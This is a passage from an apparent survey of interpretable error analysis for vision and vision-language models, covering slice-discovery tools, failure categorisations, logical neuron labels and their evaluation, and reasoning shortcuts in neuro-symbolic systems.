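| Phrase "a photo of a bicycle" | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Phrase "a photo of snow" | 0.2 | 0.9 |

To score a phrase, the program multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results. "Bicycle" scores higher than "snow" against the group's own average (0.80 to 0.61) but lower against the difference (−0.10 to 0.34), so Domino would describe the group as photographs of snow.

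Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 cases in which they already knew which groups of inputs the model handled poorly. Domino identified 36% of these groups, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, and produced the group's exact name in 35% of cases.

A phrase that fits a group of errors doesn't necessarily predict errors. Domino might describe a group as "snowy photographs" even if the classifier got hundreds of other snowy photographs right, because those belong to groups that Domino doesn't consider when it chooses the phrase. In 2023, Irena Gao and colleagues had people search for weaknesses with AdaVision, a tool that finds new images to match a written description. The groups these people found had failure rates two to three times as high as the groups found by automatic clustering.

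### Testing a description before accepting it

Later systems use language models to propose descriptions, then check them against data. LADDER, which Shantanu Ghosh and colleagues published in 2025, looks for sentences that fit a classifier's correct cases better than its mistakes. A language model reads these sentences and suggests what the mistakes have in common.

One of its test cases is a classifier that detects collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube, so a classifier can learn to detect the tube instead of the collapse. The language model might then generate the hypothesis that the classifier misses collapsed lungs in patients without tubes. To check this, the program uses a network similar to CLIP to estimate which X-rays show a tube, and compares the classifier's accuracy with and without one. If the classifier detects 285 of 300 collapsed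 lungs in patients with tubes but only 120 of 200 in patients without (invented numbers), the data support the hypothesis. If the two rates were almost equal, the program would reject the hypothesis.

Ghosh and colleagues report that LADDER was consistently better than earlier methods at finding and reducing such errors across six datasets and more than 200 classifiers. The check still depends on how accurately the network recognises tubes. If the network overlooks thin tubes, the program will compare the wrong groups.

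Even a description that passes this check may not work as an error rule. The description "it misses collapsed lungs without tubes" would become the rule that the label "healthy" is wrong if the X-ray shows no tube. If the example also included 4,000 healthy people without tubes, all labelled correctly, the rule would flag 4,080 people to find the 80 missed patients, a precision of 2%. The description is true and useful for choosing new training data, but a program can't use it to find the missed patients.

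### Categories for models that answer in words

Vision-language models take images and text as input and answer in text. Error rules are hard to apply to these models because every rule begins with a label from a fixed list, and an answer such as "the man in the black hat" isn't on one. Researchers usually sort the models' wrong answers into categories instead.

Lau, Udumulla and colleagues (2026), in *VIALS*, gave ten models 161 questions about laboratory images, such as microscope pictures and diagrams of DNA. The two best models answered only 26.5% correctly without tools. The researchers sorted the failures into seven categories. Errors of visual quantification, such as miscounting cells, were the largest category for every model, at 28.2% to 41.8% of its failures. These errors, together with choosing the wrong value, overlooking evidence and misreading the conventions of a diagram, made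 up 83% to 93% of failures. The researchers conclude that the models mostly fail at reading the image and less often at later calculations or scientific principles.

A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, assigned the categories without seeing the images. It received the question, the correct answer, and the failing model's answer and reasoning. Its instructions define the counting category as not knowing the scientific rule for what to count, and tell it to avoid general labels such as "raw perception". The conclusion, however, uses the same category to mean misreading the image. One of the printed examples fits only that second meaning, because GPT-5.6 Sol correctly ignored objects that touched the edge of the picture but counted only five of the remaining six.

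People graded 4,685 answers as right or wrong and agreed with the automatic grader in 99.9% of cases. Lau and colleagues report no such comparison for the causes of failure, where agreement would be much harder to reach.

A separate experiment supports the paper's conclusion better than the categories do. When Claude Opus 5 could crop, enlarge and measure the images with software, its accuracy rose from 24.4% to 65.8%. The tools gave it no new biological facts, so many of its original failures probably came from inspecting the image badly. But it also used 139 times as many tokens (pieces of text), so some of the gain may have come from longer reasoning.

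A category's share of failures also doesn't measure how good a model is at that skill. Counting errors made up 41.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol's failures and 28.2% of Mistral Medium 3.5's, yet GPT-5.6 Sol did better on the cell-counting questions, with 15.9% correct against 4.3%. Each failure gets only one category, and a model that misreads a diagram may fail before it starts counting.

### Eleven causes for 8,573 wrong answers

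The largest of these studies concerns questions that most people find easy, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, asked 522 of them about images and videos. People answered 93.1% correctly, and the best model, GPT-6-astra, 53.6%. Claude Opus 5 then assigned a main cause to each of 8,573 wrong answers from 24 models. In a further test, four models repeated 387 of the tasks with tools for inspecting the material, which changed the number of failures as shown on the right:

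| Cause | Share of the 8,573 failures | Failures without tools → with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Missed the decisive cue | 21.3% | 154 → 110 |
| Misidentified an object, person or role | 19.9% | 181 → 147 |
| Misjudged size, distance or fit | 12.2% | 137 → 105 |
| Misread which way something faces | 12.0% | 117 → 93 |
| Took an overlap in the picture for alignment in space | 9.1% | 102 → 101 |
| Misread motion or the order of events | 7.9% | 83 → 52 |
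| Misread a hidden quantity from its traces | 7.4% | 71 → 55 |
| Misread intentions, feelings or relationships | 4.4% | 49 → 35 |
| Misjudged a line of sight | 2.6% | 22 → 27 |
| Converted to the wrong viewpoint | 1.4% | 13 → 14 |
| Misjudged a consequence or condition | 1.3% | 12 → 15 |

The remaining 0.6% were answers that didn't commit to anything.

Claude Opus 5 was given the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, but not the image or video, so the cause of an error can be unclear. One question asks whether the letter T in a shop sign would land on a stop sign if it fell straight down. GPT-6-astra answered yes, but according to the reference answer, the T isn't directly above the stop sign. Without the photograph, nobody can tell whether the stop sign is to one side of the letter or some distance in front of the shop, and these errors would belong to different categories.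 Guo and colleagues do not report comparing the assigned causes with human judgements.

They report that the cause depends on the task far more than on the model. When at least five models failed a task, typically 80% of those failures were assigned the same cause. Some of this agreement could come from the questions. If a question asks whether something fits, a labeller will probably choose "misjudged size, distance or fit" whatever the model answered. Asking the labeller to guess the cause from the question and correct answer alone would show how much of the agreement comes from the questions.

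The results with tools are better evidence that the categories reflect real differences between errors. Enlarging part of a photograph can reveal an overlooked detail but can't restore lost depth. Accordingly, missed cues fell by 29%, while errors about overlap hardly changed. The same language model labelled both sets of failures, but arbitrary labels would be unlikely to produce this pattern.

In *AgentVQA*, Gupta, Konan and colleagues (2026) analysed mistakes by Gemini 3.1 Pro on tasks for software agents and robots. They wrote the error categories themselves, had Gemini assign them, and reviewed 100 of the assignments by hand. On website tasks, 78% of the errors they analysed were failures to locate the right button or other element.

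### Separating errors of sight from errors of knowledge

Asking the model further questions is a more reliable way to find the cause of a wrong answer. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues, 2026) uses this method with four small open models and about 7,000 questions about pictured people, places, works of art, logos, plants and animals.

Suppose a model sees a picture of a pale tussock moth and gives the wrong answer when asked where it lives. The researchers first ask whether the picture shows a pale tussock moth, then whether it shows each of three other insects. The model passes if it says yes only to the right name, which has a 1 in 16 chance of happening by random guessing. If it fails, the error is classed as "unknown entity". If it passes, they repeat the original question with the moth's name in it. A correct answer now means the model had the fact but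 couldn't retrieve it from the picture ("unrecallable fact"). Another wrong answer means "unknown fact".

| Outcome | Plants and animals | People, places, logos and paintings |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown entity | 6.4–26.4% | 9.2–22.7% |
| Unrecallable fact | 13.0–21.3% | 14.4–21.0% |
| Unknown fact | 50.7–63.8% | 36.8–37.7% |

These are ranges across the four models, as shares of all questions, including those answered correctly. Missing knowledge was usually the largest problem, whereas the two previous studies attributed most errors to perception. The choice of questions can explain this difference. Guo and colleagues excluded questions that need specialist knowledge, while Vo and colleagues deliberately asked for facts that aren't visible in the picture. A breakdown of errors therefore applies to a particular set of questions and can't show whether a model's perception or knowledge is poor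 in general.

The tests can also mistake coarse recognition for full recognition. A model may recognise only that the picture shows some pale, hairy moth, which is enough to reject three insects picked at random. If the model then answers correctly once told the moth's name, the result is labelled "unrecallable fact", although the model never fully recognised the moth. Vo and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and call the outcomes operational diagnostics, not true causes. The tests also rely on a language model, Llama 3 8B, to judge whether each factual answer is correct. But anyone can repeat them on another model, and the procedure makes the meaning of each category clear.

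### From past errors to the next one

Only someone who knows the correct answer can assign an error to the category "missed the decisive cue." The category can be used to sort past errors but not to flag new ones, since a program that could identify the decisive cue could answer the question itself. An error rule can run on a new input as long as its conditions don't depend on the correct answer.

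Error categories can serve as prediction targets. *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (Hou, Mudunuri and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5, with access to the images, to sort the errors of three models into twelve categories. The researchers then trained small networks to predict errors from the image and question alone. Given one question that a model gets wrong and one that it doesn't, these networks assigned the higher risk to the one it gets wrong about 80% of the time. They were less useful for raising alarms, since 59% to 75% of the alarms were false at the best compromise between precision and recall.

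Similar networks predicted the category of an error. Their top two predictions included the assigned category 73% to 78% of the time, partly because a few categories are very common. When every category was weighted equally, their top prediction was correct 31% to 48% of the time.

So errors are partly predictable, but a reader can't follow how the prediction is made. It comes from 2,560 numbers inside another vision-language model, plus 22 measures of that model's uncertainty. The error scores that replaced readable conditions in the work on drone images are similarly hard to interpret. Adding a checklist of all twelve category names to the prompt didn't reliably improve the models, but a network trained to write a separate hint for each image and question raised their accuracy by 3.8 to 7.7 percentage points.

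Sorting the questions instead of the errors avoids the need for a predictor. Su, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HumanSightBench*, grouped 2,876 visual questions by the ability they require. None of eight models solved more than 27.5% of the counting questions, even with three attempts at each. Whether a question asks for a count is clear before the model answers, so it could serve as the condition of an error rule:

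`error(X) ← counting_question(X)`

Such a rule would be readable and easy to apply, but its precision on everyday counting questions is unknown because Su and colleagues removed questions that the models solved too easily. They also state that a failure on one of their questions doesn't establish its cause.

### What logic adds

| | Logical rule | Sentence | Error category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Fixed once every predicate has a definition | Open to interpretation by a reader or a network | Depends on the instructions to the labeller |
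| Checking on new data | A program applies the rule and counts its errors | Someone or something must first decide which inputs fit | Someone must first know the correct answer |
| Vocabulary | Conditions that people have listed | Anything that words can express | A short list, often of about ten entries |
| Main cost | Designing conditions and obtaining true labels | Obtaining true labels and running an image-text network | Obtaining correct answers and labelling each failure |

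Rules and sentences differ less than the table suggests. Someone has to define `snow(X)` before a program can apply a rule about snow. If the definition is that CLIP's score for "snow" exceeds 0.3, the rule will flag the same photographs every time, including any photographs of white sand that CLIP scores above 0.3. A sentence with the same threshold would flag the same photographs, so the precision comes from the threshold rather than the logical notation.

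Logic becomes more useful when a description combines several conditions. Take the sentence "the classifier fails on bicycles in snow or at night without a rider". It could mean either of these:

`snow(X) ∨ (night(X) ∧ ¬rider(X))`

`(snow(X) ∨ night(X)) ∧ ¬rider(X)`

A cyclist riding through snow at noon meets the first condition but not the second, so the two readings cover different photographs. A program can also detect when two labels written in logic contradict each other, which it cannot do with categories or loosely worded sentences.

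Ordinary language is better for discovering causes that nobody anticipated, because its vocabulary is not fixed in advance. In the earlier example of the dirty lens, a language model that reads descriptions of the failed images might suggest dirt as the cause. An engineer could then define a predicate for it and count how often the resulting rule holds. The count would be repeatable, but the engineer would still need labelled images and a reliable way to detect a dirty lens.

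Categories will probably remain the usual choice for models that answer in free text, because a language model can sort thousands of answers without anyone having to design conditions. Having people independently label a few hundred of the same failures would add little work and show whether different readers understand the categories the same way.

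## Logical descriptions of what neurons respond to

The descriptions so far concern a perception model's labels or answers, but researchers have also written logical expressions to describe single neurons inside a network. These expressions could help with a problem that limited rule extraction in the 1990s. Readers could not interpret a rule about nodes 17 and 42, for example, because neither node had a known meaning. If node 17 turned out to respond to crosswalks, the rule would become partly readable, and an engineer might see why the network mistakes some highways for streets.

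### Fitting a formula to a neuron

A neuron's activation is the number it computes for an input, and the neuron "fires" when that number is high. In a convolutional network, each neuron computes a separate activation for every region of an image. A program can enlarge the map of these activations to the size of the image and mark the pixels where the neuron fires. Labelling the neuron means finding a description that fits those pixels and as few others as possible.

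Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, wrote such descriptions in logic. Their label for one neuron was

`(water ∨ river) ∧ ¬blue`

"Compositional Explanations of Neurons" studied the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, a network trained to recognise scenes such as corridors and swimming holes. The vocabulary for describing them consisted of 1,105 scenes, objects, parts and colours that people had marked in a collection of photographs. Each neuron was counted as firing only at the 0.5% of pixels where its activation was highest.

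The score for a formula is its overlap with the neuron, also known as intersection over union:

`overlap = pixels where both hold / pixels where at least one holds`

Suppose a neuron fires on 100 pixels (the numbers are invented):

| Formula | Pixels it covers | Pixels where the neuron also fires | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| `water` | 300 | 60 | 60 / 340 = 0.18 |
| `water ∨ river` | 400 | 80 | 80 / 420 = 0.19 |
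| `(water ∨ river) ∧ ¬blue` | 150 | 75 | 75 / 175 = 0.43 |

Trying every formula would take far too long, so Mu and Andreas used beam search. The program scores all single concepts and keeps the ten best. It extends each by one concept, using "and", "or" or "not", keeps the ten best again, and repeats this up to a chosen length. In the example, adding `river` to `water` hardly improves the score, but the program finds the third formula only if `water ∨ river` is among the ten it keeps.

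An earlier method, Network Dissection, labelled each neuron with a single concept. It labelled one neuron "bullring", but a formula of ten concepts showed that the neuron fires for sports grounds in general, including tennis courts and baseball fields, though not football fields. Using ten concepts instead of one raised the average overlap from 0.059 to 0.099.

Even an overlap of 0.099 is low. It corresponds to an F1 of about 0.18, because F1 equals `2 × overlap / (1 + overlap)`. The threshold partly explains the low score. A neuron that fires on 0.5% of the pixels can't have an overlap above 0.1 with a concept that covers 5% of them, even if it fires only within that concept.

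Mu and Andreas inspected 128 neurons by hand and judged that 88 of them (69%) had learned a meaningful combination of concepts. The other 40 were polysemantic, meaning that they responded to at least some unrelated things. For 28 of the 88, the words in the formula had no obvious connection. One of these formulas was `cradle ∨ autobus ∨ fire_escape`, but the pictures suggested that the neuron detects vertical rails, which the vocabulary had no word for. A reader who saw only the formula would probably have thought the neuron was polysemantic.

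### Using the labels to provoke mistakes

Mu and Andreas also measured the network's accuracy on the images where each neuron fired. Accuracy tended to be higher for neurons with better-fitting formulas (r = 0.31). In a second network, which judges whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy tended to be lower for such neurons (r = −0.60). The neurons in this network that simple formulas described best had learned crude shortcuts, such as treating the word "nobody" as a sign of contradiction. An error rule can use "this neuron fires" as a condition associated with errors, and a good label for the neuron would make that condition readable.

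They then used the labels to predict which changes to an image would mislead the network. The weights between the last layer and the scene classes showed them which neurons counted most towards each class. The neuron for water that isn't blue counted towards "swimming hole". When they coloured the water in a picture of a swimming hole blue, the network's answer changed to "grotto". Another neuron that counted towards "clean room" also responded to ice and igloos. Pasting an igloo into a picture of a corridor changed the answer from "corridor" to "clean room".

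These predictions about errors were correct, whereas few of the error rules in earlier sections were used to make predictions. But Mu and Andreas chose which examples to present and give no success rate, and some of the edits worked only at certain sizes and positions. The edits also don't isolate the neuron's effect, because adding an igloo changes the activations of many neurons at once. The blue water misled several other networks trained on the same photographs. Mu and Andreas take this as a sign of bias in the training data, in which case the labelled neuron is just one symptom of that bias. The igloo misled only the network they had examined.

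They warn against treating a label as causal proof that a network encodes a concept, or the lack of a label as proof that it doesn't.

### How stable and complete are the formulas?

The choice of threshold affects the label. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) found that lowering the threshold favours some kinds of concept over others, so the same neuron can receive a different description. They also observed that networks use weaker activations in their decisions, which a label for the top 0.5% of activations does not cover. Their method divides a neuron's activations into several ranges and finds a formula for each. The resulting description is more complete, but readers have several formulas per neuron to interpret.

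They note that making a formula longer can artificially raise the overlap, and they propose reporting other measures alongside the overlap. One is the share of a neuron's activations that the label covers. Another compares the neuron's activations on the full image with its activations when only the labelled parts are visible. If a "car" neuron stops activating once the road around the car is hidden, it was probably responding to more than the car.

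Beam search can also miss the best formula. La Rosa and Gilpin developed a search that always finds the best one among formulas built up one concept at a time (*Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, 2025). It calculates the highest overlap each unfinished formula could reach and discards those that can't beat the best found so far. On photographs with many overlapping concepts, the search took about an hour and a half per neuron, roughly as long as the original beam search.

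| Network | Formulas from beam search that differed from the optimal one | Average overlap where they differed: beam search → optimal |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 9% | 0.073 → 0.077 |
| AlexNet | 23% | 0.046 → 0.049 |
| DenseNet | 39% | 0.039 → 0.041 |

The gains in overlap are tiny, but most of the formulas that differed contained different concepts, so they would give a reader a different idea of what the neuron responds to. Even an optimal formula can still describe a neuron poorly. For DenseNet, the overlap of the optimal formulas in this comparison barely exceeds 0.04, the level below which La Rosa and Gilpin count a neuron as uninterpretable.

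Sometimes two formulas score the same and still mean different things. Beam search gave one neuron the first of these labels, and the optimal search gave it the second:

`(ball_pit ∨ flower) ∧ ¬dining_room`

`(flower ∧ ¬dining_room) ∨ ball_pit`

The first explanation implies that the neuron ignores ball pits in dining rooms. No photograph in the collection shows a ball pit in a dining room, so nobody has checked this. La Rosa and Gilpin call this part of the explanation "unverified". The search included it by accident, so an engineer would have no good reason to rely on it.

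### Labels from a hierarchy of two million classes

Compositional explanations need photographs in which someone has outlined every object. *CoSy* (2024), a paper on evaluating neuron labels, notes that these explanations apply mainly to convolutional neurons. Concept induction needs only a list of the objects in each image. In *Towards a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations*, Dalal, Rayan and colleagues applied concept induction to a network that sorts photographs into ten kinds of scene, such as bathroom, highway and street. They examined the 64 neurons in the last hidden layer, each of which has one activation for the whole image.

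The method uses description logic, a family of logics for defining classes and reasoning about what belongs to them. It underlies OWL, the standard language for such definitions on the web. The expression `footboard ⊓ chain`, for example, describes the intersection of two classes, here the images that contain both a footboard and a chain. Concept induction searches for a class expression that fits the positive examples but not the negative ones, much as Collevati and colleagues' rule learners searched for rules. Their positive examples were images with errors, while the positive examples here are images on which a neuron reaches at least 80% of its highest activation. The negative examples are images on which it reaches at most 20%. The background knowledge is a hierarchy of about two million classes from Wikipedia, which lets a program find what images have in common even if their object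 lists differ. If one image contains a taxi and another a van, both contain a vehicle.

The program ranks expressions by coverage, the share of all examples that an expression places on the correct side. Coverage barely distinguished good labels from bad ones. Of the 64 neurons, 50 fired for at least one image, and all 50 received a label with a coverage of 0.96 or more. One neuron's label, "paper towels, jar", had a coverage of 0.999, but none of the 87 new pictures of paper towels and jars activated the neuron.

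This is probably because negative examples far outnumber positive ones. With 10 positive and 990 negative images, a label that fits no image has a coverage of 0.99.

### Confirmation on new pictures

Dalal and colleagues therefore treated each label as a hypothesis. They searched Google Images for the label, ran the network on 80% of the pictures, and considered the label confirmed if the neuron was active on more than 80% of those. A neuron labelled "crosswalk" was active on 165 of 186 pictures, or 88.7%. Pictures found with other neurons' labels activated it 28.9% of the time.

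The paper describes a neuron as "active" when its activation is above 80% of its maximum, but later presents the same percentages as counts of any activation above zero, so the test is easier to pass than it appears. The neuron labelled "central reservation" (the strip between two carriageways) was active on 95.5% of the pictures of central reservations and on 85.0% of the other pictures.

The researchers used the remaining 20% of the pictures for a Mann–Whitney U test. This test ranks the pictures by how strongly they activate the neuron and checks whether those that match the label rank higher than chance would explain. It suits activations because it doesn't assume they follow a bell curve. For the crosswalk neuron, the average activation was 4.17 on pictures of crosswalks and 0.67 on the others, a difference far too large to be chance.

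They compared the results with labels from two neural methods. In the first, GPT-4 received lists of the objects in the positive images and in a smaller selection of negative images, and proposed what distinguished the two groups. The second, CLIP-Dissect, uses CLIP, the image-and-text model behind Domino, to choose labels from 20,000 common English words.

| | Concept induction | GPT-4 | CLIP-Dissect |
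|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons with a confirmed label | 20 | 27 | 8 |
| Labels that also passed the statistical test | 19 | 25 | 8 |
| Different labels among these | 18 | 14 | 5 |

The label "building" failed the statistical test for concept induction. One of GPT-4's two failures appears to result from a misprint, since the published z-score of −2.4 corresponds to a p-value of 0.016, not 0.164. GPT-4 should therefore probably have 26 labels that passed.

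Dalal and colleagues conclude that concept induction performed best, but the ranking depends on the measure, because GPT-4 found confirmed labels for more neurons. However, many of GPT-4's labels, such as "bathroom", "kitchen" and "street scene", are close to the scene classes that the network was trained to return, so neurons just before the output can be expected to respond to them. A label such as "teapot, saucepan", if correct, gives an engineer a better idea of what in a kitchen activates a neuron.

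The researchers also trained simple classifiers to recognise each concept from the activations of all 64 neurons together. Average accuracy was about 92% for the concepts from concept induction and from CLIP-Dissect, and 88% for those from GPT-4. The concepts included some that no single neuron had been confirmed to detect, so the layer evidently contains information that labels for single neurons miss.

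### When a neuron fires for something else

A neuron that responds to images its label doesn't cover may indicate a type of error the network could make. The crosswalk neuron also responded to some pictures of fire hydrants, central reservations, and roads with cars. If the network uses this neuron to recognize streets, it could mistake a highway with similar markings for a street.

Dalal and colleagues measured how often neurons respond to things other than their label at different activation strengths. The "central reservation" neuron was active on 85.0% of pictures of other things, but its activation exceeded 40% of the maximum on only 19.7% of them and 60% on only 2.9%. Combining neurons also reduced these errors: one skyscraper neuron was active on 54.9% of the pictures without skyscrapers, but four such neurons were all active on only 13.1%. The four were all active on 80.6% of the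 skyscraper pictures, compared with 99.4% for the single neuron.

The paper calls these shares "error margins" and interprets them too favourably. A neuron labelled "buffet" exceeded 20% of its maximum on 12.4% of the pictures without a buffet. According to the paper, when the neuron does so, the detection is wrong in at most about 12.4% of cases. This confuses the share of buffet-free pictures that trigger a detection with the share of detections that are wrong, which also depends on how common buffets are. Suppose 10 of 1,000 photographs show a buffet and the neuron responds to all ten. It also responds to 12.4% of the other 990, or about 123, so about 92% of its detections are wrong.

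The margins also changed with the data. They were often lower on photographs from ADE20K, which had supplied the network's training images, but the margin for "buffet" at this strength rose to 25.8%. For the crosswalk neuron, the share above 40% of the maximum rose from 1.5% to 9.8%.

### Sanity checks for neuron labels

Papers use different measures to judge neuron labels. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tested 18 of these measures. In its introductory example, a neuron fires for pets, and the test data consist of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

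| Label | Share of the firing images that fit the label | Share of the images fitting the label that make the neuron fire | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first share is the same for "pet" as for "animal", which is too broad, and the second is the same for "pet" as for "dog" or "cat", which are too narrow. Only the overlap identifies "pet" as the correct label.

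Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two checks. In the first, they removed a correct label from a random half of the images that had it. In the second, they doubled the number of images with the label by adding it to random images that lacked it. A reliable measure should give the altered label a lower score. Only five measures passed both checks: overlap, F1, correlation, cosine similarity, and the area under the precision-recall curve. Many of the others failed because most neurons fire rarely, so the many images without the concept dominate the score.

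Their results support the measure that Mu and Andreas used but weaken the evidence for the labels from concept induction. Coverage is ordinary accuracy, which failed both checks. The rule that a neuron must be active on 80% of the pictures for its label uses the second share in the table. When Oikarinen and colleagues removed half of a label's pictures, this share fell for only 46% of the neurons they tested. The Mann–Whitney test has the same weakness because its statistic is equivalent to another measure that failed this check.

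So a neuron that responds to all kinds of road markings could pass both of Dalal and colleagues' tests for a crosswalk neuron. Its response to a highway would then look like the neuron's error, when in fact the label was wrong. Calculating the overlap on the same pictures would have been a better test.

Passing the checks is the minimum requirement for a measure. A further comparison used neurons whose function was already known. Correlation identified the correct labels more reliably than overlap did, probably because overlap reduces each activation to "fires" or "doesn't fire".

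Another way to handle an uncertain label is to give several candidates. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) presents a procedure that returns a set of candidate concepts, with a statistical guarantee on how often such sets contain the right one. For the crosswalk neuron, the set might contain "crosswalk", "road" and "bushes". An engineer would learn less from this set than from a single label, but would be less likely to rely on a wrong label.

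### Does the neuron cause the mistake?

Even a perfect label describes only which inputs activate a neuron. Oikarinen and colleagues call the neuron's effect on the network's output equally important, but their framework doesn't cover it.

Suppose a network labels 60 photographs of highways "street", and the crosswalk neuron fires on 50 of them. An engineer can silence this neuron by setting its activation to zero, then run the photographs again. If 40 of the answers change to "highway", while silencing a randomly chosen neuron from the same layer corrects only two, the crosswalk neuron contributes to the mistake. If silencing the crosswalk neuron corrects only three, its firing mostly accompanies the mistake. Its firing might still be a good condition for an error rule, but retraining the network to change this neuron would achieve little.

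Dalal and colleagues' tests measure which pictures activate a neuron, so they can't distinguish these two cases. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) sets out a fuller procedure for language models. Earlier work had reported that small sets of neurons cause these models to invent answers, and the paper proposes five checks on such findings. One check compares the effect of silencing the chosen neurons with that of silencing the same number of random neurons from the same layers.

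Another check repeats the search at least five times on resampled data and measures how much the resulting sets of neurons overlap, using the same formula as for pixels. An average below 0.7 is a warning that the result depends on the particular examples. If two searches each select ten neurons and share seven, the overlap is 7 out of 13, or 0.54, which is below the threshold.

A third check is to look for neurons outside the set whose activations closely follow those of a neuron inside it, because these near-duplicates can make an intervention misleading. If a second neuron carries the same information about road markings, the network may keep mistaking highways for streets after the engineer silences the crosswalk neuron, even though both neurons contribute to the error.

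## When a model's symbols do not mean what their names say

Researchers have to find labels for neurons after training, and the labels may be wrong. Another design names the symbols before training. A network first predicts attributes that people have chosen, such as the number of engines on an aircraft, and a logical program works out the answer from them. If the answer is wrong, an engineer should be able to find the attribute that the network misread. This works only if each output stands for the attribute in its name, which training often doesn't ensure.

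### Attributes first, logic second

Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, explain the design with a simplified driving task. A network looks at a dashcam image and estimates the probability of several attributes, including `red_light` and `pedestrian`. A fixed rule turns these into an action, where ↔ means "exactly when":

`stop ↔ red_light ∨ pedestrian`

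Suppose the network gives `red_light` a probability of 0.9 and `pedestrian` 0.2. One common method calculates the probability of each action by adding up the probabilities of all combinations of attributes that lead to it. The car may go only if neither attribute is present. If the two are independent, the probability of going is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, and the probability of stopping is 0.92.

Training requires only a label for the correct action in each image. Labelling every attribute as well costs far more, so developers usually don't do it. Without those labels, training does not directly check the model's attribute predictions.

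In a concept bottleneck model, the final step isn't a fixed rule. The model learns it from data, typically as a weighted sum of the attribute scores. ("Concept" is this literature's word for a named attribute, and the bottleneck is the requirement that all information pass through the concepts.)

When the logic is fixed, the trace from answer to attributes can be exact. *Formal Explanations for Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2024) gives a method for finding a set of network outputs that forces the program's answer and includes no unnecessary ones. In one example, the program must decide whether the handwritten binary number 000 is greater than 101. The first digit of each number is enough to show that it isn't, so a trace can leave out the other four. This guarantee covers the program's reasoning, but not whether the network read the digits correctly.

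### Tracing mistakes about aircraft

In *NeuroSymbolic Approaches as a Vector for Assured Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Ly, Richards and colleagues at the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory applied the design to two collections of overhead images of aircraft. They trained it with ISED, which samples possible attribute values and runs the program on them, so the program doesn't have to consist of smooth arithmetic.

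The system classified 89.7% of the aircraft in the RarePlanes collection correctly, compared with 92.1% for an ordinary network. On MTARSI, it classified 91.1% correctly, compared with 92.5%. It therefore made about 30% more errors than the ordinary network on RarePlanes and 19% more on MTARSI. Ly and colleagues report that, in return, engineers can trace a wrong answer to the specific attributes that the system's network misclassified.

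The abstract of their report gives no figure for how often such a trace was right. One could check this by comparing the attributes that the system reported for each misclassified aircraft with those that people annotated in RarePlanes. The annotated attributes include the aircraft's role, propulsion, and numbers of engines and tail fins, according to IQT's *You Only Look Once Multi Faceted Object Detection w RarePlanes*, a guide to training detectors on the collection.

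Even when a network's symbols agree with the annotations, they might not mean what their names say. In an earlier study by an overlapping team, Richards and colleagues had a network describe everyday photographs with 11 attributes, from which a program identified ten classes. The scheme gives wheels to planes but not to ships. The researchers point out that a plane's wheels may be retracted in the photograph. The network must still report wheels for the program to answer "plane", so it has to recognise the plane first and then add the wheels. If it mistakes a ship for a plane in the same way, the trace will show `has_wheels` as the error, which only restates the wrong class.

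For aircraft, a stronger test would be to edit one engine out of a picture and see whether the engine count changes while the other attributes stay the same.

Accuracy also fell more on the everyday photographs, from 77.2% for an ordinary network to about 71%. On pictures of leaves, where the attributes were visible properties such as shape and texture, the best symbolic version reached 85.0%, close to the ordinary network's 86.3%.

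### Right answers from wrong symbols

A more general objection to tracing is the reasoning shortcut, in which a model gives right final answers while its symbols stand for the wrong things. In the driving task, one network might swap the two attributes, and another might merge them by reporting `red_light` for both:

| In the image | Correct network | Swapped | Merged | Action in all three cases |
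|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | neither | neither | neither | go |
| Red light | `red_light` | `pedestrian` | `red_light` | stop |
| Pedestrian | `pedestrian` | `red_light` | `red_light` | stop |
| Both | both | both | `red_light` | stop |

All three networks choose the right action every time, so training on actions doesn't favor the correct network. More images wouldn't help, because the table already covers every case.

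Now suppose the swapped network mistakes a postbox for a person and stops the car. The trace shows `red_light`. An engineer who trusts the trace will conclude that the network has trouble with traffic lights and may collect thousands of pictures of them, which won't fix the mistake.

The consequences are worse if someone reuses the attributes with another rule. Marconato and colleagues describe an autonomous ambulance that may pass red lights in an emergency. With the swapped network, it would mistake a pedestrian for a red light and drive on. A formal proof that the vehicle always stops when `pedestrian` is true wouldn't prevent this, because the proof is about the network's output with that name, not about people in the road.

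The researchers say such models can still be useful, because shortcuts do no harm if the only goal is accurate answers that obey the rules. This is a fair defence of the models' performance, but it means giving up the claim that their symbols explain their decisions.

### Counting the wrong meanings

Let g be the true combination of attributes in an image, α(g) the combination that the network reports, and β the rule that turns attributes into answers. A shortcut is any α that changes at least one combination but satisfies this condition:

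`β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data`

In simple cases one can count the shortcuts by hand. Suppose a network reads two handwritten bits and a program checks whether they differ. The pairs 00 and 11 both lead to "same", so the network can read either pair as 00 or 11 and the answer will still be correct. Likewise, it can read either 01 or 10 as 01 or 10, since both lead to "different". This gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible mappings, of which one is the intended reading and 15 are shortcuts. If the network has to read each bit separately, the only shortcut left is to read every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0.

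More generally, if M combinations lead to the same answer, a network can report them in M^M ways without changing the answer, only one of which is correct. Suppose the driving rule also requires a green light before the car may go. Then one of the eight combinations of the three attributes means "go" and the other seven mean "stop". A network that can learn any mapping has 7⁷ − 1 = 823,542 shortcuts.

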